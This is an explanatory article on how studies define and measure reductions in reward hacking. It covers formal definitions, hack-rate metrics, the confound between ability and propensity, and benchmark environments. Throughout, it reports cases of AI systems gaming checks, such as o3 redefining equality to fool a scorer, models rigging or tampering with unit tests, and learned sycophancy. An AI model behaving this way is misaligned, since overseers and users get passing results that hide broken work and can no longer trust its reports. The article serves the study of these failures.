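# How studies define and measure reductions in reward hacking

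## What these papers mean by reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on the measure used to train or test it but does not do what its developers or users wanted. For example, a boat in a racing game circles to collect power-ups and never finishes the race, a chatbot learns to flatter users because flattery earns better ratings, or a coding model rigs the tests meant to check its program. These measures are nearly always stand-ins for what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests, which stand in for working code.

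Many papers now report methods that reduce reward hacking, but the term does not mean the same thing in all of them. A method can reduce hacking in one sense and leave it unchanged in another.

### Training on a stand-in

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Leap years must be divisible by 4, and century years must also be divisible by 400. The developer writes three tests: 2024 (yes), 2023 (no) and 1900 (no). Here are four programs the model might produce, with their results on the tests and on every year from 1801 to 2200.

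| Program | Tests passed | Years answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes on every input | 0 of 3 | 0 of 400 |
| Yes if the year divides by 4 | 2 of 3 | 397 of 400 |
| Yes only for 2024 | 3 of 3 | 304 of 400 |
| Full calendar rule | 3 of 3 | 400 of 400 |

The share of tests passed is the proxy reward, the score that training or selection uses. The true reward is the score that would measure what the developer wanted, which here is the share of years answered correctly. Developers use a proxy because nobody can compute the true reward for most real tasks, although anyone can in this toy case. The program that answers yes only for 2024 (the rigged program) exploits a loophole in the tests, which contain only one leap year.

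Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns a policy for collecting as much reward as it can over time. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible output. If training rewards passing tests, then whenever the model happens to write the rigged program, it receives the full reward, and the update makes the model more likely to write that program again.

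Often no automatic test exists, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model usually scores each answer, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this single score has to represent many different human concerns, and that it also reflects features that merely tended to win approval, such as an authoritative tone. Reviewers who compare two leap-year functions without running them may favour the one with confident comments, and a policy trained on their preferences will learn to write confident comments. A variant replaces the reviewers with another AI model, whose blind spots then affect the scores. Automatic tests don't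 depend on reviewers' taste, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

A developer can optimize a proxy reward without training the model. In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If N is large enough, the candidates will include a rigged program that ties for the highest reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that optimizing a proxy at inference time often makes a loss of real performance unavoidable. When a model repeatedly grades and revises its own drafts, its internal scores can also rise while the drafts drift from the real objective, as the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes.

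To restrain all this, developers commonly charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the output, *r* the proxy reward and π_ref the starting model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to produce an output than the starting model was. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Suppose the starting model writes the full calendar rule once in a hundred attempts and the rigged program once in ten thousand. Both pass every test, so without the penalty the objective would not favor either one. With the penalty, the policy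 that maximizes the objective still writes the full rule a hundred times as often as the rigged program.

### Definitions by outcome

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

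$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. For example, changing from the divide-by-4 program to the rigged one raises the share of tests passed from 2/3 to 1 and lowers the share of years answered correctly from 0.99 to 0.76.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions that are unhackable over the set of all stationary policies must rank every policy identically, unless one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions never rank two points in opposite orders over a region with volume, they must have the same contour lines. A useful simplification of a reward function can therefore be unhackable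 only over a restricted set of policies. As an example, they describe a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms, which its owner values equally. It is safe to reward the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not for the attic alone, because cleaning just the attic would then score higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

Under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, almost any practical proxy is hackable, even before training. They call this definition arguably too strict and note that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. Hackability means only that hacking is possible, so it has no rate that a training method could lower.

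In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) wanted a definition that identifies actual cases of reward hacking. They use a policy that represents ordinary behaviour, such as the language model before reinforcement learning, to decide whether the proxy was reasonable and how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. They argue that a drop in true reward from optimizing the proxy is not enough. If a designer optimized the exact negative of the true reward, performance would collapse, but nobody would call this hacking, because the score was never a reasonable proxy. A policy that ends up mediocre has not obviously hacked anything either, so the definition needs a threshold.

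A reward R̃ counts as a proxy for the true reward R if the two correlate over the states and actions that this reference policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0$$

The subscript μ_ref means that the average runs over what the reference policy does, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π optimized for R̃ earns less true reward than the reference policy did:

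$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R).$$

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. But a policy optimized for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely and left other cars stuck on the ramps. They find the same pattern in four other environments, including one for training a language model.

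Under this definition, whether training counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy. If the starting model writes the divide-by-4 program nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, its average true reward is 0.89. Training that converges on the rigged program lowers this to 0.76, so it counts as reward hacking. A weaker starting model that crashes nine times in ten averages only 0.10. The same training improves its true reward sevenfold, so it doesn't count as hacking, though a programmer reading the code would probably still call it hacking.

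### Hacking as conduct

That programmer is using a different concept, which much of the recent work on language models shares. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as a hack if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. This definition does not depend on what the model was rewarded for in training. In these cases, the model receives the task in words and has access to the scoring method or can infer it.

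METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the term for cheating on an evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 model a task in which a scoring program compared its output with the right answer, and o3 redefined the equality operator so that every comparison came out true. METR acknowledges in a footnote that the model receives no reward for its scores on METR's tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of coding agents, mixes this sense with another. It defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent, but it measures whether finished products such as Codex and Claude Code cheat on programming problems.

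Definitions based on conduct leave open whose intention counts. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. This covers looking up the answer online as well as fooling the grader. The longer NIST write-up sets aside whether the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong, since the measurement is spoiled either way. That is reasonable for a testing body but less satisfactory for anyone who wants to know about the model's dispositions. The evidence on those is unclear. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed, possibly from honest misunderstanding.

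The papers also disagree on whether an exploit has to affect the result to count as a hack. A model might write the full calendar rule and, as a precaution, also overwrite the test file so that it always reports success. The labelling rules for one environment in *SimHack* (2026) make this a hack, because the output shows an intent to hack even though the solution works. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as a hack only if it earns the proxy reward while the loophole exists and fails once the researchers remove the loophole. The calendar function would pass either way, so the response would not be a hack under that definition.

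### Exploiting a training reward and gaming a task

The online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* names the two things that the term covers. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* occurs when reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well under the training reward but that the developers would have preferred not to reward. No one can diagnose it from a model's behaviour alone, because it also depends on the reward the model trained on and the reward the developers had in mind. *Task gaming* is cheating on a task given in the prompt, and an observer can recognize it without knowing how the model was trained.

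The two often coincide, as when a model learns to rig tests because its training rewarded rigged tests. But each also occurs alone.

Learned sycophancy is an example of exploitation without gaming. If a reward model scores agreeable answers higher than its designers intended, the policy learns to be agreeable. When a user asks for an opinion on a poem, there is no test for the model to cheat on. Rogero describes another case from OpenAI, whose engineers built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of the ChatGPT model came to mention them excessively.

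The clearest demonstration of gaming without a faulty reward is an experiment in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests at any cost. The model special-cased its code to the tests 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only the honest solutions, checked the resulting 146 by machine and by hand, and fine-tuned the same model on them with the instruction deleted. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked more than the original model, while a control trained with the instruction left in the prompts hacked less than the original.

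The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. Half of those passages mentioned the tests and about a third stated an aim of passing them, so the model learned to think about passing tests even as it learned to write correct code. However, GPT-4.1, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less after training on the same data, and the researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The result still shows that a model can learn to cheat without being rewarded for cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that a model can also pick up the habit by imitation. It was enough for 1% of the data the model imitated to be examples of hacking, and later reinforcement learning amplified the habit.

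It is less clear what happened in commercial models. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training because cheating was rewarded. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and in every pair the rate of gaming was 32% to 170% higher after training. This fits METR's account, but they note that the models may instead have met no loopholes in training and learned to game by generalizing from legitimate problem-solving. If so, fixing the training reward would not stop the gaming.

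### The main kinds of mitigation

Proposed remedies act at different points.

- Better or combined reward models give the policy less to exploit, whether developers enlarge the model, average several, or train an adversary to hunt for its errors, as in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026); with automatic tests, the equivalent is to close the loophole.
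- Bias penalties subtract the part of a score that comes from a known irrelevant feature, most often the length of the answer.
- Limits on drift hold the policy near its starting point, usually through the KL penalty, though Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a different measure of distance (the χ² divergence) that charges far more for outputs the starting model would almost never produce.
- Penalizing or discarding flagged samples relies on a detector, which may be a rule, a classifier, a language model or a person; METR warns that penalties may teach a model to hack in ways the detector misses.
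- Changed prompts alter what the model reads while it trains. The prompts in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) run from a request to hack at every opportunity to a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. Permission to hack during training goes by the name of inoculation prompting, and its purpose is to keep the habit from spreading to situations where nobody gave permission.

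### Measuring outcomes and measuring conduct

Skalse and Laidlaw define hacking in terms of policies and their average rewards, so no single output is a hack. To show that a method prevents hacking in Laidlaw's sense, a researcher needs the true reward, or something close to it, for both the trained policy and the reference policy on the same prompts. Under a conduct definition, the researcher instead labels each attempt and calculates a hack rate, the share of attempts that exploit a loophole. This doesn't require an overall true reward, but the researcher must decide what counts as a hack and which attempts to include in the denominator.

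The two measurements can disagree about the same model. The starting model had an average true reward of 0.89. Suppose that after some mitigation, the trained model writes the rigged program in 40% of attempts and the full calendar rule in the rest, for an average of 0.90. Its hack rate is 40%, but it is not hacking by Laidlaw's definition because its average true reward is higher than the starting model's. Conversely, a reward model that favors short code might move a good policy from the full rule to the divide-by-4 program, which lowers accuracy slightly below the reference policy's. That is hacking by Laidlaw's definition, provided the scores tracked accuracy to begin with, but the hack rate is zero because every program is an honest attempt.

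Even a single measurement of a model's conduct can combine different kinds of reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, distinguishes between exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the environment that runs the code, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It recommends against combining these into one rate. It also recommends that researchers report whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole.

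## How solving more tasks can look like hacking less

A lower hack rate doesn't show whether a model has become less inclined to use loopholes or only better at programming. A better programmer gets stuck less often, so it has less occasion to use a loophole. Two papers could therefore agree on what counts as a hack and each report a training method that halved the hack rate, even though only one method made its model less inclined to hack.

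This worry assumes that models hack mostly when honest work is failing, and *Breaking Bad* (2026) gives some support for that. It tracks a signal inside a language model that the current task is going badly. The signal rose before a hack, and its values in hacking runs diverged from those in other runs about five turns beforehand. Most of this evidence comes from coding problems that conflicting tests made impossible. Results were similar in a setting with solvable problems, but it included only five hacking runs.

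### Four outcomes of an attempt

Every attempt at a task either passes the proxy or fails it, and either solves the task or doesn't.

| | Solves the task | Does not solve the task |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the proxy | Legitimate success | Hack |
| Fails the proxy | Correct work wrongly rejected | Honest failure |

A developer can learn only which row an attempt belongs to from the proxy reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that if an automatic checker never rejects correct work, the full training record (prompts, responses and the checker's labels) looks statistically the same whether or not the accepted responses include hacks. So no monitor that uses only this record can detect the hacks, however much of it the developer keeps.

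The researchers also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers added correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers and used them to push training away from the errors, 95.2% were correct. So studies have to measure the solve rate with something other than the proxy, which here was the checker.

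### Three ways to halve a hack rate

Let *s* be the solve rate and *p* the hacking propensity, the chance that the model hacks when a loophole is open and it has not solved the task. Assume for now that a loophole is always open, that every hack passes the proxy, that every correct solution passes too, and that hacks occur only where the model has not solved the task. The hack rate *h*, as a share of all attempts, is then

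$$h=(1-s)\,p.$$

The proxy pass rate is *s* + *h*. If a solved task earns a true reward of 1 and any other task earns 0, the average true reward is *s*, so the proxy-true gap is (*s* + *h*) − *s* = *h*.

A hypothetical model that solves 40 of 100 problems and hacks half of the other 60 has a hack rate of 30%. Here are three altered versions of it.

| Version | Solve rate *s* | Propensity *p* | Hack rate *h* (also the gap) | Proxy pass rate | Hacks as a share of passes |
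|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 50% | 30% | 70% | 42.9% |
| A: more ability only | 70% | 50% | 15% | 85% | 17.6% |
| B: less propensity only | 40% | 25% | 15% | 55% | 27.3% |
| C: weakened training | 25% | 20% | 15% | 40% | 37.5% |

A developer might get version C by stopping training early or by holding the model too close to its starting point, so that it learns less of everything, including how to hack. The hack rate and the gap fall by half in all three versions, but the true reward rises in A, stays flat in B and falls in C.

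The true reward alone would make B look like a failure, although B is the only version in which a mitigation did exactly what it was supposed to do. The proxy pass rate drops in both B and C, so a drop could mean either that the model is refraining from hacks or that its ability to solve tasks has been damaged. Propensity shows no change in A, but it ranks C best even though C has lost more than a third of its legitimate solutions.

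Hacks as a share of passes fall most in A, where the model is exactly as prone to hack as before. This share can fall even when hacking gets worse. If the solve rate rises from 20% to 60% and the hack rate from 10% to 20%, the hacked share of passes falls from 33% to 25%, even though propensity rises from 12.5% to 50%. This is why Moya and colleagues' correction targets the probability of a hack.

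More elaborate statistics inherit the problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker judge model, and compared this with training in which a critic argued against each solution before the judge ruled. They measure reward hacking as a fall, over the course of training, in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the truth. Under the assumptions above it works out as

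$$\text{MCC}=\sqrt{(1-p)\cdot\frac{s}{s+h}}.$$

That gives 0.53 for the starting model and 0.64, 0.74 and 0.71 for versions A, B and C. Lower propensity improves the coefficient most, but greater ability alone also improves it.

Kenton and colleagues also report accuracy and reward. Without the critic, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. A change in ability alone can't produce that combination. If the judge passes more attempts while fewer are correct, hacks must make up a larger share of the unsolved attempts, unless the judge had earlier been rejecting many correct answers. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and then held up for much longer.

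A paper should therefore report at least *s* and *h* together, because every other column of the table follows from them. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly recommends that safety evaluations in general should not combine capability and behavioural robustness into one score.

The tasks also have to stay fixed, because easier tasks produce results like version A's even when the model hasn't changed. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents built statistical models from datasets with a planted shortcut, and the hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. The researchers suggest that larger datasets make the legitimate signal easier to fit.

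### The cases in real data

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report enough data in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* to run the calculation. They gave language models hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of models judged whether each solution derived its answer or replaced the essential step with a guess or a search. For example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root and searched nearby numbers until a product matched. The solve rate here is their "derivation-adjusted accuracy", the share of answers that are both correct and properly derived.

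They then tried prompts that discouraged shortcuts and let the model abstain. Under the standard prompt, three strong models hacked 22.3% of attempts and properly solved 34.7%, which implies a propensity of 34%. A prompt that stated the grading rule but still allowed legitimate enumeration cut hacks to 12.6% and left proper solutions at 35.1%. Propensity fell to 19% with no loss of ability, which closely matches version B. A stricter prompt required the model to set out its plan in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed. It cut hacks further, to 6.9%, but also lowered proper solutions to 31.3%. In physics alone, it cut hacks from 10.1% to 4.3% and reduced proper solutions by more than a fifth. The stricter prompt's results are closer to version C, though a chart of hack rates would show it as the more successful prompt.

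Khalifa and colleagues found the same division in training. Every mitigation they tried on one model kept hacking below 20%, but only penalties and filtered training data preserved the model's legitimate performance.

A result can also resemble version B because the test environment changed, rather than the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) hardened its environments, mainly by protecting the evaluation code and restricting file access. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This result is useful to anyone who runs such environments, but it isn't evidence about the models' propensity to hack, because they had fewer loopholes to use.

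### What to divide by

Papers use different denominators for the hack rate, and the choice can reverse a ranking. The first three columns of figures below come from Ren and colleagues. The last column is the number of hacks divided by the number of all attempts that lack a proper solution.

| Model | Properly solved | Hacks per attempt | Hacked share of correct answers | Hacks per attempt not properly solved |
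|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 64% |

GPT-5.5 hacks in a far smaller share of its attempts than GPT-5.2, but a slightly larger share of its correct answers are hacks. The hacked share of correct answers is the measure to use when deciding how far to trust a correct answer, while the last column shows how the model behaves when stuck.

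The last column also shows that failing more often only partly explains why the weaker models hack more. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by 46 points in hack rate per attempt. If GPT-4.1 kept its propensity but solved as many problems as Gemini, its hack rate would fall by 22 points. If its propensity first fell to Gemini's, the same gain in ability would then lower the rate by only 8 points. The share of the difference attributed to ability depends on which change is made first, so no single figure is correct.

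A model's hacking rate can look low because the denominator includes runs in which it recorded no experiment. Prasad and colleagues found that the model Kimi K2.5 hacked in 20.8% of its 178 judged runs, by far the lowest rate of the seven agents they tested. But 99 of those runs recorded no experiment, and the model hacked in 46.8% of the remaining 79.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable exploits in text games. They report both a hack rate and a "hack-free win rate", which is the share of games without a hack that the model won. Reporting both is better than reporting only one. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B hacked at nearly the same rate (9.5% and 9.0%), but Claude won 58.3% of the games in which it didn't hack, while Gemma won 39.6%.

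However, the hack-free win rate equals *s*/(1 − *h*) in the notation above, not *s*. It is 57% for the starting model and 47% for version B. Version B solves as many tasks as the starting model, but failures that used to count as hacks now count as clean losses, so a real reduction in hacking looks like lower ability. Multiplying the win rate by 1 − *h* would recover the solve rate if both figures had the same unit, but in the overall rankings from Roth and colleagues, the hack rate covers runs of three games and the win rate covers single games.

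### Where the formula misleads

The equation *h* = (1 − *s*)*p* always holds if no attempt counts as both solved and hacked, but it could be wrong to read *s* as ability and *p* as a separate tendency to hack.

Hacking can displace correct solutions. A model that could solve 70% of its tasks but takes a loophole in half of all attempts, whether or not it needs to, would solve 35% and hack 50%. Without the habit, it would solve 70% and hack none, doubling its true reward with no gain in ability. Ren and colleagues saw something like this on competition mathematics, where a prompt that demanded proof that the answer was necessary or unique raised proper solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%. They did not see proper solutions replace hacks on the hardest problems. Displacement is also likely where the loophole scores better than honest work, as in two of the three BAITBENCH tasks. An evaluator can check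 for displacement by measuring the solve rate with the loophole closed.

Hacks can also accompany correct solutions. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) separately counts coding responses that hack outright, those that tamper with the test function but also solve the problem correctly, and those whose tampering fails. In one training condition, on the easiest third of problems, 0.17% of responses were outright hacks, but 9.64% tampered with the tests. A hack rate that requires a wrong solution would miss nearly all of this tampering.

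A hack may also fail to raise the score. Only 7% of GPT-4.1's hacks in the science problems produced a correct answer, so its accuracy exceeded its proper solve rate by only 4.4 points, although its hack rate was 60.4%. The proxy-true gap is a very poor estimate of how often such a model hacks. *EvilGenie* also recorded hard-coded answers that failed even the visible tests.

The gap can also overstate hacking, because a weak checker passes honest mistakes. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests a task asked for, but put them in a new file when the grading rubric called for an existing one. The benchmark gave the agent credit it hadn't earned, but the agent hadn't exploited anything. If the checker also rejects correct work, those rejections offset hacks in the average. For example, if 10% of attempts are hacked and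 another 10% are correct but rejected, the gap is zero.

Measured propensity depends on which tasks remain unsolved. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks. Of the other 60, 30 are of medium difficulty and 30 are hard, and it hacks 30% of the medium tasks and 70% of the hard ones. It therefore hacks 30% of all tasks (its hack rate) and 50% of unsolved tasks (its propensity). If it then learns to solve the medium tasks, its hack rate falls to 21% and its measured propensity rises to 70%, though its behavior on the hard tasks has not changed. Comparing two models only on tasks that neither solves avoids this problem but leaves a smaller sample.

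### Whether a gain in true reward is enough

Laidlaw and colleagues would not consider version A a confound. On their definition, hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's, so a mitigation is meant to raise the true reward, by whatever route. They therefore compare methods on true reward alone. In a simulator of insulin treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, the reference policy scores −72.6 thousand on patient health, a policy optimized for the proxy without restraint scores −599.0 thousand, and the best version of their penalty scores −47.6 thousand. These scores would be more useful to a doctor than a count of exploitative doses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also judges hacking by true reward. It proves that the policy that maximizes its repaired reward never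 earns less true reward than the reference policy, and concludes that the repaired reward is not hackable.

This position is sound when the true reward includes everything that matters and the test tasks resemble the ones the system will face. Part of the dispute is also about terminology, since the two sides measure the two different phenomena that *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates. But a paper's claim to have reduced hacking usually leads readers to expect the system to behave better elsewhere, and a gain in true reward doesn't support that expectation.

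Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, define hacking in a way that means a higher true reward doesn't show that an agent hacks less. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. It hacks by putting less effort into the others than the best use of the same total effort would. For example, suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent gives the unmeasured one half the weight of the measured one. It spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other, although an even split would be best. With one unit of effort, it achieves a true value of 1.34 out of a possible 1.41. With four units, it achieves 2.68 out of 2.83, which doubles the true reward with the same 80/20 split of effort.

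A gain can also be temporary. In one of the simulations by Moya and colleagues, hacks made up 30% of passes at the start. With no change in the training, correctness rose and then fell, while the hacked share of passes kept growing. An evaluator who measured true reward during the rise would have concluded that the model had improved and would have seen no sign of the later decline.

The simplest way to test the reply is to use harder tasks, where *s* falls and *p* remains. Suppose the four versions keep their propensities but solve far fewer tasks.

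| Version | Solve rate on harder tasks | Propensity | Hack rate on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| A: more ability only | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| B: less propensity only | 10% | 25% | 22.5% |
| C: weakened training | 5% | 20% | 19% |

Versions A and B had the same hack rate on the original tasks, but A now hacks nearly twice as often as B.

Several studies found more hacking on harder tasks. In the condition of *Audit Where Hacks Pay* described above, outright hacks rose from 0.17% on the easiest third of problems to 4.46% on the hardest. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses at a hidden word, and the hack rate rose at each step for most of their five models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploits stayed rare on tasks of one or two steps and increased sharply at five. Ren and colleagues found hacks in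 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to research-frontier problems. Accuracy on the textbook problems was 89.1%, which left few attempts where a model might hack. The figures imply a propensity to hack of 17% to 20% in those remaining attempts, far higher than the overall rate of 2.2%. EvilGenie, which found less hacking by models that solved more tasks, therefore could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

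It is still only an assumption that propensity carries over. Khalifa and colleagues saw less hacking on harder programming problems, where the hacks were also harder to carry out. In BAITBENCH, the task with no honest solution, predicting coin flips, had the least hacking (16.3%, against 72.5% and 82.5% on the other two tasks), although its judges also applied a lenient rule about reading the answers. Harder tasks leave more room for hacking, but a model can hack only if it can find and use a loophole.

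Someone who cares only about outcomes could still prefer A on the harder tasks, because the table above gives an honest failure and a hack the same true reward of zero, and A scores 20% to B's 10%. This comparison assumes that a hack does no more harm than an honest failure, but a program that rigs its tests may go into use, whereas one that fails them goes back for repair. If each hack does harm equal to a fraction *c* of the value of a real solution, version A is worth 0.20 − 0.40*c* and version B is worth 0.10 − 0.225*c*, so B is better once *c* exceeds about 0.57. On the original tasks, where the two hack equally often, A is better whatever the value of *c*. An advocate of the true-reward view can fairly answer that a proper true reward would include this harm from the beginning, but the evaluator would have to know how often the model hacks to calculate it.

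## Environments where the true reward can be computed

To report both a solve rate and a hack rate, an evaluator needs a measure of success that isn't used in training. The most direct approach is to build a task simple enough for a program to compute the true reward exactly, train the model on a flawed proxy, and compare the proxy reward with the true reward.

### Gridworlds and simulators

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) presents a set of small puzzles on a grid. Each puzzle has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, a robot earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, and every tomato looks watered while the robot stands in a sprinkler. The hidden function counts only tomatoes that are really watered, so a robot that stays in the sprinkler receives more reward than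 its performance score reflects.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan and colleagues extended the approach to larger simulators. One is the motorway simulator in which self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps. In another, the policy sets the lockdown level during a COVID-19 epidemic, and in a third it sets insulin doses for patients with type 1 diabetes. The epidemic proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and a policy optimized for it keeps lockdowns strict even when infections are rare. The true reward in such a simulator is exact because the designers specified it, but people could still disagree with their choices, such as how much weight to give political cost.

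### A penalty for leaving familiar situations

Laidlaw and colleagues used the tomato puzzle and these three simulators to test a penalty that follows from their definition of a proxy. Their proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations that a reference policy visits. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, and call the correlation *r*. The proxy then splits into a part equal to *r* times the true reward and a remainder that doesn't correlate with the true reward at all. Optimizing the proxy can raise either part, but the remainder can rise only a little unless the new policy visits very different situations. This gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

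$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}$$

Each Δ is the new policy's gain over the reference policy, measured in those standard deviations. *D* is the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state. It is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus one. If *r* is 0.8, *D* is 1 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If *D* is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

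The method therefore maximizes the proxy return minus a multiple of the square root of this divergence. The usual KL penalty averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so a situation that the new policy visits 1,000 times as often as the reference policy contributes only 6.9 per visit, compared with 999 in the χ² divergence. The usual penalty also compares only the choices that the two policies make within each state, and ignores which states they end up in. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each decision barely differs from the reference policy in its choices, but the shortfalls add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures detects the difference, but the comparison can't be calculated directly in a large simulator. The researchers therefore estimate it with a second network, which they train to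 tell the two policies' visits apart.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
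| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In a fifth environment, the researchers train a language model, but the "true" reward is only a larger reward model, which they found a policy could also hack.

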